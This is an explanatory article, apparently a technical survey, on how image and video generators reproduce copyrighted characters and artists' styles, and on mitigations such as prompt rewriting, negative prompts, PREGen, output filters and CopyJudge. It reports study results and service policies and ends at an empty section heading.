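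ChatGPT has also reproduced artists' signatures, including Steinberg's, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026). Copyright generally does not cover names, so a signature by itself may not infringe. It can still mislead people about who made a picture, which is more a matter for trademark and related law. It is also good evidence that the model learned from signed work, because no system would produce "BLOPER" by chance. According to TechSpot, the New Yorker says it has never allowed any developer of language models to train on its cartoons, and OpenAI declined to explain how its models learned the signatures.

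### Whether anyone should own a style

Artists who want more protection point to lost work. A cartoonist writing on New York Cartoons says that jobs that used to pay the rent and give younger artists a start are disappearing as clients decide that a generated picture is "close enough". Artists can lose this work even when no generated picture is a copy of theirs. An artist spends years developing a recognisable style, and a client can get something like it for almost nothing. The law professor Robert Brauneis, quoted in The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), said that it had never been possible to imitate individual creators' styles so well and so cheaply.

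The usual objection to letting artists own a style is that it would also stop people from learning from each other. In Frochte's measurements, CSD places Levitan's landscapes closer to Shishkin's than to each other. If Shishkin had owned his manner of painting forests, Levitan might have needed permission to paint the way he did. About a fifth of the artists in that collection would have had the same problem with another artist, and a court would have had to decide who came first.

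This is a strong objection to owning a style in general, but a weaker one to a narrower rule that stops a company from selling imitations of a living artist on request. Levitan could not produce thousands of imitations of Shishkin a day for anyone who typed the name, and a rule about names would leave painters free to learn from anyone. Artists can also protect the marks that identify them. In a comment on The Daily Cartoonist's article, Mark Mayerson suggested that cartoonists register their names and signatures as trademarks, as the comics artist Don Rosa did with his name.

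### What the services refuse

OpenAI already had a narrower rule of this kind for pictures, under which DALL·E 3 declines to imitate a living artist. During the Ghibli episode, the company told reporters that ChatGPT refused to imitate the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. That distinction is awkward for Studio Ghibli, because people closely associate its look with one living director, Hayao Miyazaki.

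In July 2026 ChatGPT began refusing direct requests to copy a named author's style. Hajdari (2026) reported that this covered famous authors, living or dead. According to The Next Web, an audit published on 15 July found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July it was also refusing to imitate Ernest Hemingway and Charles Dickens. The reports do not describe a similar change for images.

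The Next Web infers that OpenAI extended its restriction from living authors to any author whose work is still in copyright. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Dickens died in 1870 and his novels are long out of copyright. The blog Copyhype (2026) takes the change as a sign that OpenAI may expect to be liable for what its models produce, separately from any liability for how it trained them.

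In the same audit, Perplexity also refused to imitate living authors, Claude and Copilot complied but added caveats about originality, and Gemini complied without caveats. The audit did not cover pictures, so it does not show how these companies treat requests for a living painter's style.

The clearest recent change for images came after Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI during its New Yorker investigation. ChatGPT began to show a warning when users asked for cartoons in the magazine's style, but it was still putting real cartoonists' signatures on some of its generic cartoons when Nieman Lab published its findings in October 2026.

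## Rewriting prompts and steering away from characters

A service can reduce the risk from vague prompts without retraining its model. It can replace the user's prompt with a safer one, or give the model a second text that describes what to avoid. Unlike a refusal, both methods give the user a picture.

### How rewriting works

In prompt rewriting, a language model receives the user's prompt and the service's instructions, then writes a new prompt. The image or video model receives only the new prompt.

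One purpose of rewriting is to add detail. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, the rewriter for Google's Veo video models can add descriptions, camera movements and sound effects, because more detailed prompts produce better videos. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says a language model such as GPT-5.5 revises image prompts "for improved performance".

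The other purpose of rewriting prompts is to remove protected content. To test this, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions that users had extracted from ChatGPT's DALL·E 3 system, adapted to emphasise copyright. OpenAI's real instructions may differ. GPT-4 had to avoid mentioning or describing a copyrighted character and instead describe a different one in about sixty words, with different colours, hair or other defining features. For artists with work later than 1912, it had to replace the name with three adjectives, a movement or period, and the artist's main medium.

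Rewriting a prompt to improve quality can conflict with steering it away from characters. "Videogame, plumber" doesn't mention clothes, so a rewriter that adds detail has to invent them. Language models have probably read far more about Mario than about any other video game plumber. If the rewriter adds a red cap and a moustache, it has turned a vague prompt into a description of Mario. Rewriting only for quality could therefore increase the risk of infringement.

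Even a rewriter with copyright instructions can make this mistake. When the prompt was "Mario", GPT-4 removed the name but kept nearly everything else. Its rewritten prompt described a middle-aged man "of Italian descent" in a red shirt and blue overalls, and listed a bushy moustache and a red cap as his most distinctive features. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they also required GPT-4 to state each person's descent and not to alter the origins of fictional characters. *Tackling GenAI Copyright Issues* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) found that "Italian plumber" alone seems to be strongly associated with Mario.

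Playground v2.5 produced 30.3 of the fifty characters without rewriting and 14.3 with it. The rewrites that failed contained more of each character's top five caption keywords, an average of 0.667 compared with 0.387 in those that succeeded. He et al. also generated a hundred rewrites per character and ranked them by how similar their encodings were to that of the character's name. The most similar rewrites produced 20 characters and the least similar produced 12. Choosing the rewrite least similar to the name would therefore help, but about a quarter of the characters would still appear.

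Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, proposed a more systematic rewriter. A language model splits the prompt into parts such as subject, clothing and setting. The system compares each phrase with a list of phrases associated with protected characters and logos, using the cosine similarity of their encoded forms, and the highest similarity is the phrase's risk. It then looks for replacements for the riskiest parts and scores each candidate:

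score = λ × reduction in risk + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original phrase

A higher λ favours safety over keeping the user's meaning. In one example, "A cheerful plumber fixing a sink, red cap, blue overalls, photo" became a request for a smiling technician in a neutral-coloured cap and work uniform. The new prompt is probably safer, but it removes the plumber as well as the red cap. Yin and colleagues illustrated the rewriting step with examples but did not measure how often it prevents copying.

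Scoring phrases separately can also fail on vague prompts. "Video game" and "plumber" are each harmless, but together they suggest Mario, so a rewriter needs to assess the whole prompt.

### How a negative prompt works

Ordinary guidance compares the user's prompt with an empty one. As Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, explain, a negative prompt simply takes the place of the empty one:

guided prediction = negative + w × (prompt − negative)

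In the earlier example, guidance at w = 3 raised the redness of a spot from 14 to 22. If the negative text "Mario, red hat" gives a prediction of 16, guidance instead lowers the redness to 16 + 3 × (14 − 16) = 10.

The toy example with plumbers shows how a negative prompt affects whole pictures. Suppose a picture of Mario fits the negative text "Mario" with probability 0.5, and a picture of a generic plumber fits it with probability 0.01. Without the negative prompt, each extra unit of guidance multiplies the odds of getting Mario by 6. The negative prompt divides that factor by 50 (0.5 / 0.01), which reduces it to 0.12.

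| Guidance w | Mario's share with an empty prompt | Mario's share with "Mario" as the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 15% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% |

At a guidance strength of w = 1, the negative prompt has no effect because it cancels out of the formula. Above that, Mario becomes less likely as guidance gets stronger. So whether strong guidance increases the risk for a vague prompt depends on what the service compares the prompt with.

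If the user types only "Mario" and the service uses "Mario" as the negative prompt, the formula's two predictions are identical and their difference is zero. The model then makes its ordinary prediction for "Mario" without any guidance. This probably explains why He and colleagues still got 23.7 of the fifty characters when they used each name as both the prompt and the negative prompt.

Telling a model in the prompt to leave something out works badly. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 200 prompts that regularly make FLUX-dev, an open image model, add an object the prompt does not mention. For example, it often adds a bathtub to "A bathroom" and usually gives a doctor a stethoscope. The object was absent from 14.4% of pictures made with the original prompts, 3.9% when the prompt also said "without"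 the object, and 71.1% when the object was given as a separate negative prompt.

The ordinary negative prompt also lowered the pictures' average quality from 4.73 to 3.91 on a five-point scale, as scored by an automatic judge. One reason is that the unwanted character often shares features with what the user wants. Mario is a plumber, so steering away from Mario can also mean steering away from plumbers.

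Ko and colleagues therefore subtract only the part of the negative signal that the prompt does not share. Suppose the network represents a text with two numbers, one for being a plumber and one for being Mario, and that the prompt is (4, 0) and the negative text is (3, 2). Subtracting the whole negative text leaves (1, −2), which removes most of the plumber signal. Their method subtracts only (0, 2), the part at right angles to the prompt, and leaves (4, −2). In their tests, the unwanted object was absent from 86.9% of pictures, and the quality score was 4.63. The tests used ordinary objects, not copyrighted characters.

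### Combining the two methods

He and colleagues tested prompt rewriting and negative prompts, separately and together. The table shows how many of the fifty characters Playground v2.5 produced, averaged over three runs. Of the two keyword rankings described earlier, "caption keywords" come from the one based on LAION captions, and "similar keywords" come from the one based on encoded similarity to the character's name.

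| Negative prompt | Character's name as prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character", five caption keywords and five similar keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Character's name and five caption keywords | 20.7 | 5.0 |
| Character's name, five caption keywords and five similar keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

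The full combination reduced the copying total from 30.3 to 4.3, a fall of 86%. Consistency with the user's request (CONS), a loose measure, rose from 0.75 to 0.81, probably because the rewritten prompts were more detailed.

The same combination reduced the total from 33.0 to 1.7 for Stable Diffusion XL, from 24.7 to 4.7 for PixArt-α and from 33.7 to 2.0 for DeepFloyd IF. It worked less well on the video model VideoFusion, where the total fell only from 28.3 to 11.3.

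He and colleagues also tested negative prompts on requests that did not name the character. They left the requests unchanged and added only the character's name as a negative prompt. With the sixty-word descriptions, the total fell from 21.0 to 10.3. With five caption keywords, which are closer to a vague prompt, it fell from 19.7 to 12.3. Negative prompts therefore help when the user has not named a character, but on their own they leave about half or more of the characters in the output.

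### Knowing which character to avoid

Every effective negative prompt in these experiments used the target character's name or keywords, which the researchers could supply because they knew which character each prompt was meant to produce. A real service that receives "videogame, plumber" would first have to work out that Mario is the likely result. The only negative prompt that needed no such knowledge, "copyrighted character", did not help.

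He and colleagues tested two ways of getting this information, using 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. Asking a language model whether the text resembled any copyrighted character gave the right answer 95% of the time, and comparing the text with a database of character descriptions did so 93% of the time. They concluded that such a detector would be fairly easy to build.

That conclusion is reasonable for detailed descriptions, but "videogame, plumber" gives a detector much less information. The test also scored only whether the detector noticed a resemblance, while the system must also name the right character to write the negative prompt.

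The language model wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts, but false alarms matter less here than in a filter that refuses requests. If the system adds "Mario" as a negative prompt to a request for a plumber in a kitchen, the user may never notice.

Some vague prompts can produce any of several characters. For "superhero", a negative prompt that names Superman may produce Batman instead. The service could list both, and Ko and colleagues show examples of one negative prompt removing two things at once, such as the stethoscope and male gender from an image of a doctor. Excluding every well-known superhero this way would be much harder, and the list would still leave out the obscure ones.

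### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su took a different approach, based on the idea that copyright gives stronger protection to more distinctive works. They define the originality of a picture c, for a given prompt x, as its average distance from the other pictures y that fit the prompt:

originality(c | x) = average of d(c, y)

The distance d between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their encoded forms. A real distribution of all possible pictures is not available, so the system uses samples from the image model. It generates several pictures, calculates how far each one is from the rest, and returns the one with the lowest average distance.

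For example, suppose it generates three pictures, and the distances are 0.2 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. The average distances are 0.35 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.45 for C, so the user gets B.

This can fail badly when the model strongly associates a prompt with one character. If twelve of twenty pictures show Mario and the other eight each show a different plumber, the Mario pictures are closest to the rest, so the system will probably choose one of them.

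Chiba-Okabe and Su therefore added rewriting and called the combined method PREGen. A language model first writes a version of the prompt without protected content. It then writes twenty variations of that version in four groups of five, using the earlier variations in each group to avoid repetition. The image model makes one picture from each variation, with the character's name and five caption keywords as a negative prompt. The user receives only the most typical of the twenty pictures.

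PREGen was tested on the same fifty characters, using names and descriptions of about fifty words. The table shows how many characters appeared, averaged over three runs. The "standard method" is rewriting the prompt and adding the same kind of negative prompt.

| Model and prompt | No intervention | Standard method | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, names | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α, names | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
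| Stable Diffusion XL, names | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Playground v2.5, descriptions | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α, descriptions | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, descriptions | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When prompts named a character, PREGen removed at least half of the characters that the standard method had left. When prompts only described a character, the difference is too small to be sure of. On Playground, the standard method let through four characters in 150 pictures and PREGen let through none.

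The descriptions also seem to have been an easier test than those of He and colleagues, because they produced far fewer characters without any intervention. At least one description wrongly gave Mario a blue cap.

PREGen has three drawbacks. It makes twenty pictures to deliver one, though ten were enough to match or beat the standard method. The result may also be further from what the user asked for. CONS stayed about the same as with the standard method or rose slightly, but PREGen seemed to stray more on a stricter measure, which compared the picture with the user's full prompt. Finally, because PREGen deliberately picks the most ordinary hero, it may disappoint a user who wants a striking new one.

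PREGen also requires the name of the character to avoid, which it uses in its negative prompt. Comparing varied pictures does not require the name, so it would be useful to test the comparison without the negative prompt on requests such as "videogame, plumber".

### Telling the model to be original

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes far fewer resources. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, tested two kinds at the insurance company Munich Re. With task instructions, they told the model to produce "an entirely original creation" with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. With chain-of-thought prompting, they gave it steps to follow, from imagining a new interpretation to checking that the result is legally distinct.

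Chain-of-thought prompting comes from language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The image models in this study do not write anything out or check their finished pictures, so the steps in a chain-of-thought prompt can affect the picture only as extra words.

The researchers used the same fifty characters and had people who knew the characters judge the pictures. Their rewriting only replaced the character's name with ten keywords, which for Mario included a red hat, a moustache and blue overalls. The table shows the percentage of characters for which the judges found infringement.

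| Method | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name, with chain of thought | 38% | 80% | 62% |
| Name, with task instruction | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Keywords instead of name | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Name, with name as negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Keywords, with name as negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Keywords, negative prompt and chain of thought | 0% | 2% | 6% |
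| Keywords, negative prompt and task instruction | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The task instruction worked well on Stable Diffusion 2 but made little difference to the other two models when the prompt still contained the character's name. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models may have memorised the characters more strongly. Another possible reason is that, out of five candidate wordings, they chose the one that worked best on Stable Diffusion 2.

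The instructions helped more when combined with keywords and a negative prompt. But each percentage is based on fifty characters, so the fall from 10% to 4% on PixArt is a difference of three characters.

Sarna and colleagues scored each picture's relevance by comparing it with the character's ten keywords. Adding either instruction usually lowered this score by 5% or less, and by about 10% at most. Using the character's name as a negative prompt lowered it more, by about 15% on Stable Diffusion 2. On Stable Diffusion 3, the negative prompt sometimes left an empty background with no character, which counts as a success if the only aim is to avoid infringement.

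This measure probably exaggerates how much users with vague prompts lose. The keywords include the features that make Mario recognisable, so an excellent picture of a different plumber would lose points for lacking a red hat. CONS has the opposite problem, because changing anything except the general trait barely affects the score. It would be fairer to ask people who had typed "videogame, plumber" whether they were happy with what they got.

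### What current services allow

Rewriting works with any model that accepts text, so it suits services that do not let users set a negative prompt. A business that builds on another company's model can rewrite its customers' prompts before sending them on. But that company's service may rewrite them again and restore details the business removed.

Developers can sometimes see how their prompts were rewritten. OpenAI returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". For Veo 2, Google Cloud returns the rewritten text if the original prompt was shorter than thirty words, as most vague prompts are. It also lets developers turn the rewriter off, though the videos may be worse. Runware, a company that offers access to other companies' models, lists prompt enhancement as always active for Veo 3.1 in its documentation.

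Negative prompts are less widely available. Veo has an optional setting for them, according to Google Cloud, but Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends a different model, Gemini Omni Flash, for most video work. That model has no separate negative prompt, according to EvoLink's *gemini-omni-flash-text-to-video API* and Runware. EvoLink tells users to write exclusions such as "No dialogue" into the main prompt. In the tests by Ko and colleagues, this kind of wording made the unwanted object appear more often, though Gemini Omni Flash may follow exclusions better than the FLUX models did.

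Many fast open models also cannot use an ordinary negative prompt. Guo and Du explain that developers train these models to finish in one to eight steps without guidance. Adding guidance anyway oversaturates the colours and can mix the unwanted thing into the picture. On FLUX-schnell, a four-step model, Ko and colleagues found that an ordinary negative prompt kept the unwanted object out of only 31% of pictures and lowered the quality score from 4.48 to 2.46. Their method kept it out of 85%, with a quality score of 4.39.

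Guo and Du have another method for fast image and video models. It feeds the negative text in alongside the prompt but reverses the sign of its contribution, so the effect is strongest in the parts of the picture that most resemble the unwanted thing. The method beat earlier ones on Guo and Du's own set of difficult requests, such as a bicycle without wheels. Ko and colleagues got much worse results from it, with the unwanted object absent from only 27% of FLUX-schnell pictures, so its success may depend on the requests and settings.

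Both methods require access to the model's internals, so the company that runs a closed service could use them, but its customers could not.

### Writing a prompt that leaves less to chance

Users can also reduce the risk by specifying more details. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends describing the subject, composition, style and constraints, then refining one thing at a time. This advice is meant to improve the picture, but it can also help users avoid a famous character if the details they choose differ from that character's.

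Adding detail to a prompt helps avoid a character only when the detail doesn't fit that character. "A cheerful plumber with a moustache in a colourful platform game" is more specific than "videogame, plumber", but probably more likely to produce Mario, because the added details describe him.

Someone who needs a plumber for a game could start with the parts of Mario that the model is likely to add, and choose something different for each. In place of a short man with a moustache, the hero could be a tall woman in her seventies with cropped white hair. A long yellow raincoat could replace the red cap and blue overalls, and a leaking submarine could replace the bright landscape with mushrooms. The prompt might then be:

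"A tall plumber in her seventies, with cropped white hair and a long yellow raincoat, repairs a leaking submarine. The image is a side view from a video game, painted in muted watercolours."

The new prompt does not mention Mario, even to exclude him, because his name could make him more likely to appear. Strong guidance should now make him less likely to appear, as with the earlier request for a young woman in grey overalls. If the first result still has a red cap, the user can ask to change only the cap to a grey woollen hat. Some services make this easy. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* describes how users can change one part of a video through conversation while keeping the rest.

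The rewriting experiments are the closest test of this advice, since GPT-4 was told to invent a different character in detail. They suggest that the advice works when the new description is different enough and fails when it keeps the old features. They do not show how well people would do this themselves. A careful description can also match a minor character the user has never heard of.

A service that receives the prompt "videogame, plumber" could ask the user, "What should the plumber look like?" The user would then choose the features that the model would otherwise take from Mario. This extra step will annoy people who wanted the model to decide. The service could ask only when it expects the model to produce a famous character, but it would then need the same kind of detector that a negative prompt needs.

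Another option is to show several interpretations of the prompt. Many services already offer more than one picture, but these may all show the same character if they come from the same prompt. If each of four pictures independently has a 60% chance of showing Mario, all four will show him 13% of the time. If the service instead wrote four prompts for plumbers of different ages, builds and clothes, and this lowered the chance to 20% for each picture, all four would show him less than 0.2% of the time.

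PREGen already produces this kind of variety but shows the user only one result. None of the experiments above measured what happens when users answer a question or choose between interpretations. Choosing has a weakness, because at least one of the four pictures would still show Mario 59% of the time. Most people would pick another picture, but if the character were less famous, they might prefer it to the original designs, perhaps because a professional drew it and it looks better.

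## Filtering requests and checking outputs

A service can also refuse a request before generating anything or withhold the result afterwards. It usually checks the prompt text first and the finished image or video last.

All eleven closed models that Hoag and colleagues tested in March 2026 refused some requests on intellectual property grounds, but the rates varied widely. The models refused requests involving company logos least often and reproduced logos most often.

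### Checks on the prompt

The simplest check compares the prompt with a list of protected names. It is fast and blocks prompts such as "Mario eating a pizza", but it misses "videogame, plumber", which contains no name. It can also block harmless requests, such as a birthday card for an uncle called Mario or a travel poster for the Turkish city of Batman.

A classifier can instead estimate which character a prompt is likely to produce. This worked well on the detailed descriptions that He and colleagues tested, but vague prompts are harder because the same prompt can produce either a harmless picture or a protected character.

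If a prompt returns a protected character in 2 pictures out of 100, refusing it prevents those two but also loses 98 harmless ones, and allowing it lets the two through. Even a perfect prompt classifier can't separate the two pictures from the rest, because the result also depends on the starting noise. Only a check on the output can detect that a particular picture contains a character nobody requested.

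A classifier is more useful for the prompt "videogame, plumber", which returned Mario 60% of the time in the earlier example. But a refusal would confuse a user who had not asked for anything protected. Scenario, a platform that offers other companies' models, warns customers in *Content Policy & Copyright* (2026) that a blocked request may produce an error message, a copyright warning or no output at all, and that Scenario cannot find out why a provider rejected a particular prompt.

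If the service also rewrites prompts, it should check the new version as well as the original, because rewriting can add a character's features.

Researchers have shown that people who want a protected character can often get past filters, but users with vague prompts are not trying to.

### Checks on uploaded material

Many video services let users upload reference files for the model to follow. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once, according to ByteDance Seed. For the previous version, ByteDance's editing app CapCut blocked uploaded images that contained real faces or copyrighted characters, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports.

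Checking uploaded images for copyrighted characters can stop a user from animating a picture of Spider-Man. It can't help when the user uploads nothing, or when the upload is harmless but leaves important details for the model to fill in. If someone uploads a drawing of an empty street and asks for a superhero to land there, the drawing passes the check, and the superhero's appearance is left to the model.

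### Checks on the finished picture or clip

An output filter needs something to compare the result with. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* describes one that encodes a clip as a list of numbers, v, and compares it with the encoded form, z, of every picture in a database of protected characters:

s(v, z) = v · z

The filter flags a clip if its highest score against any reference picture is at least 0.77. It also returns the matching picture and the character's name, so a human reviewer can see why the clip was flagged. The researchers describe a flag as a signal for human or legal review, not a finding of infringement.

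The threshold of 0.77 was set with clips made from copyrighted pictures that a user had supplied. A character that the model adds by itself may look less like any single reference, so the threshold could be too high for vague prompts. The filter also cannot identify characters missing from its database, which are most likely to be obscure ones that users also fail to recognise.

Lowering the threshold catches more characters but also flags more coincidental resemblances. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) set its thresholds by measuring how closely human artworks in the same style resemble each other, and flagged an AI picture only if its closest match was nearer than 99% of those human matches. It still flagged five pictures for resembling a religious scene by the Renaissance painter Correggio. They shared its warm colours and painterly texture, but not its subject or composition.

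A video filter also needs a rule for combining the scores of individual frames. Suppose a character is on screen for 3 seconds of a 30-second clip, and frames with him score 0.9 while the rest score 0.4. A filter that uses the highest score would catch him, but one that averages the scores would miss him, because the average is 0.45, well below the 0.77 threshold.

Scoring a clip by its highest-scoring frame means any single frame can cause a false alarm. A 30-second clip at 24 frames per second has 720 frames. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of frames, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 51% of harmless clips (1 − 0.999^720). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower. Under the same assumptions, checking one frame per second would flag about 3% of harmless clips, but could miss a character who appears for less than a second.

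Sound needs a separate check, because a clip can show an original plumber character while playing a familiar game's theme. Video platforms match uploads against databases of known recordings. This matching works less well for generated music, which can follow a protected melody without reproducing any existing recording. No one seems to have published a test of sound filters on clips generated from vague prompts.

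### How CopyJudge compares two pictures

A high similarity score does not show whether two pictures share protected expression or only common elements. In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with a method modelled on the abstraction-filtration-comparison test. US courts developed this legal test mainly for software, drawing on a 1930 ruling by Judge Learned Hand.

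CopyJudge compares a generated picture with one particular copyrighted picture. For a vague prompt, a service would first have to find a likely match, for instance with a database search like the one above. CopyJudge then works in three stages, using GPT-4o to interpret the pictures:

1. **Abstraction.** One copy of the model describes both pictures in terms of composition, theme, colours, textures and unusual features. For Mickey Mouse, the description includes his pose, black ears, red shorts, yellow shoes and white gloves.
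2. **Filtration.** A second copy removes whatever copyright probably does not protect, such as generic ideas, common patterns and material in the public domain. In the Mickey example, it keeps his facial features and the exact combination of shorts, shoes and ears.
3. **Comparison.** Three more copies each score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1, and give their confidence and reasons. They read each other's answers and score again until all three scores are within 0.1 of each other, or until they have done five rounds. A final copy then gives the overall score.

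In the published example, one judge scored the two Mickeys at 0.6 because the poses differed, the others gave 0.9, and the final score was 0.9. The judges also see example pairs that people have scored, to bring their scoring closer to human scoring.

#### Agreement with people

Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. For each, they hand-picked one infringing and one harmless picture from each of three image models. The table shows how many pictures each method flagged, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. F1 combines the share of infringing pictures caught with the share of flags that are correct. PDF-Emb is a copy detector trained on human similarity scores.

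| Method | Infringing cartoons flagged (of 30) | Harmless cartoons flagged (of 30) | Infringing artworks flagged (of 30) | Harmless artworks flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyJudge | 25 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| PDF-Emb | 29 | 22 | 23 | 4 |
| SSCD | 30 | 25 | 28 | 4 |
| Pixel difference | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 |

SSCD, the copy detector used in the memorisation studies, did well on artworks, where infringing pictures tend to keep the original's composition, but on cartoon characters it flagged nearly all the harmless pictures too. CopyJudge did much better on the characters, though the researchers chose the examples and set each method's threshold to maximise its F1 score.

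The results were much weaker on D-Rep, a collection of 4,000 test pairs that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as infringement. CopyJudge classified 75.7% of the pairs correctly, while PDF-Emb, which had been trained on other pairs from the same collection, classified 79.9% correctly. But the published figures imply that only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, so a system that never flagged anything would have classified about 73% correctly. CopyJudge caught just under half of the infringing pairs, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct.

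A further test on 200 of these pairs measured how much each part contributed. GPT-4o alone had an accuracy of 73.7% and an F1 score of 42.4. Adding the abstraction and filtration stages raised these to 76.5% and 44.8. Adding the human-scored examples instead gave the same accuracy and a higher F1 score, 48.4. The full system reached 78.5% and 51.7. The stages modelled on the law helped a little, but the human-scored examples helped at least as much.

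The human scores are also an imperfect standard, because they measure how similar two pictures look. Two photographs of the same ordinary sofa can look very similar without either one infringing the other's copyright.

### What to do after a picture fails

The service can refuse to deliver a flagged picture, but a user with a vague prompt would usually accept a different one. The easiest remedy is to generate again with new starting noise. Suppose "videogame, plumber" returns Mario 60% of the time, and a filter catches 90% of the Marios and wrongly flags 5% of other plumbers. If the service keeps generating until a picture passes, it needs a little over two attempts on average, and Mario's share of the delivered pictures falls to about 14%:

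(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

An output check can also identify which character a negative prompt should exclude. *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence in which a model that can interpret pictures identifies the protected character in the output. The system then generates again, using that information as a negative prompt. The service therefore doesn't have to predict from the words "videogame, plumber" that Mario will appear.

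CopyJudge revises the prompt instead. When a picture scores too high, another model receives both pictures, the prompt, the score and the judges' reasons. It rewrites the phrases that seem to have caused the resemblance while trying to keep the rest. The image model then generates a new picture, and the process repeats until the score is low enough.

In one example, the original prompt named Mickey Mouse and asked for large round ears, red shorts and oversized shoes. The revised prompt asked for a cheerful cartoon mouse with "large, rounded features, bright attire, and an energetic demeanor". The revised prompt is vaguer because it removes Mickey's distinctive features without replacing them, so the model could easily add Mickey's features back. CopyJudge might catch this because it checks each new picture, unlike a rewriter that runs only once.

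Liu and colleagues tested the revisions on DALL·E 3 with prompts that produced protected characters and artworks without naming them. The average infringement score, on CopyJudge's scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.55 for characters and from 0.70 to 0.43 for artworks. Adding "without" and the name of the work to the prompt lowered the scores only to 0.71 and 0.69. This agrees with the evidence that image models handle exclusions in the main prompt badly.

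The researchers also searched for better starting noise while keeping the prompt unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 2, with prompts that named the cartoon characters, this lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.67. Revising the prompt lowered it to 0.45, and combining the two methods lowered it to 0.35. Changing only the noise might work better for vague prompts, since they fit more images that don't show the character, but the researchers did not test any vague prompts.

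These scores probably make the revisions look more successful than they were. CopyJudge both guided the changes and scored the results, so the process could find prompts that produced similarities CopyJudge missed. The score of 0.55 is also an average, so some of the pictures may still have shown an obvious Mickey. In a fairer test, people who had not seen CopyJudge's scores would judge the final pictures.

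### Why a good filter blocks so many harmless pictures

CopyJudge flagged none of the sixty harmless pictures in the table, but with a sample that small, its actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. At that rate, a large service would wrongly flag many of its outputs, because most of them are presumably harmless.

Suppose a service generates a million pictures, and 1% show a protected character. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other pictures.

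| | Protected character | No protected character |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Delivered | 1,000 | 940,500 |

Only about 15% of the blocked pictures (9,000 of 58,500) show a protected character. If protected characters appeared in only 0.1% of pictures, that share would fall below 2%. Xu and colleagues found a high share of false alarms, and the share may be even higher in everyday use because their benchmark deliberately included many well-known characters.

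A second check of the blocked pictures can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. The number of harmless pictures blocked falls from 49,500 to 4,950, but the number of delivered pictures showing protected characters rises from 1,000 to 1,900.

The second check can be slower and more expensive because it handles far fewer pictures. CopyJudge would suit this role. It needs at least six GPT-4o calls per comparison, and up to eighteen if the judges' answers keep differing. That would be expensive for a million pictures but more manageable for 58,500.

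The prompt can also help the service interpret a flag. Mario appears in 60% of pictures generated from "videogame, plumber", so about 96% of the same filter's flags on those pictures would be correct. A service could use a lower flagging threshold for prompts that often produce copyrighted characters and a higher one for prompts such as "a dog in a park". A prompt classifier too unreliable for deciding which prompts to refuse could still help set the threshold for the output check.

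### Parody, licences and the public domain

Even a filter that recognised every character would block some lawful pictures. In the United States, a parody that comments on the original can be fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A parody of Mario has to remind people of Mario, so it will score high for likeness. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* acknowledges that a similarity score cannot capture whether a use is transformative, which courts consider.

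A picture doesn't show whether the customer has a licence to use the character in it. An advertising agency working for Nintendo may be allowed to generate Mario, but its pictures could look the same as an unlicensed customer's. The service would need a record of which customers may use which characters, and for what purposes.

Checking outputs for old characters requires knowing which versions are still under copyright. In CopyJudge's Mickey example, the filtration stage kept the round black ears and the oval eyes without separate pupils as distinctive features. Mickey had both in *Steamboat Willie*, which was already out of US copyright. The system could therefore count public-domain features as evidence of infringement. The answer may also differ between countries, because copyright terms vary.

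Parody and licences matter less when the prompt is vague. Someone who types "videogame, plumber" is probably not commenting on Mario, and is unlikely to have a licence to use him. A service could therefore be strict about characters the user didn't request and more lenient when the user names the character and explains the purpose. It can only tell these cases apart by comparing the output with the original prompt.

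### Seedance and the Hollywood studios

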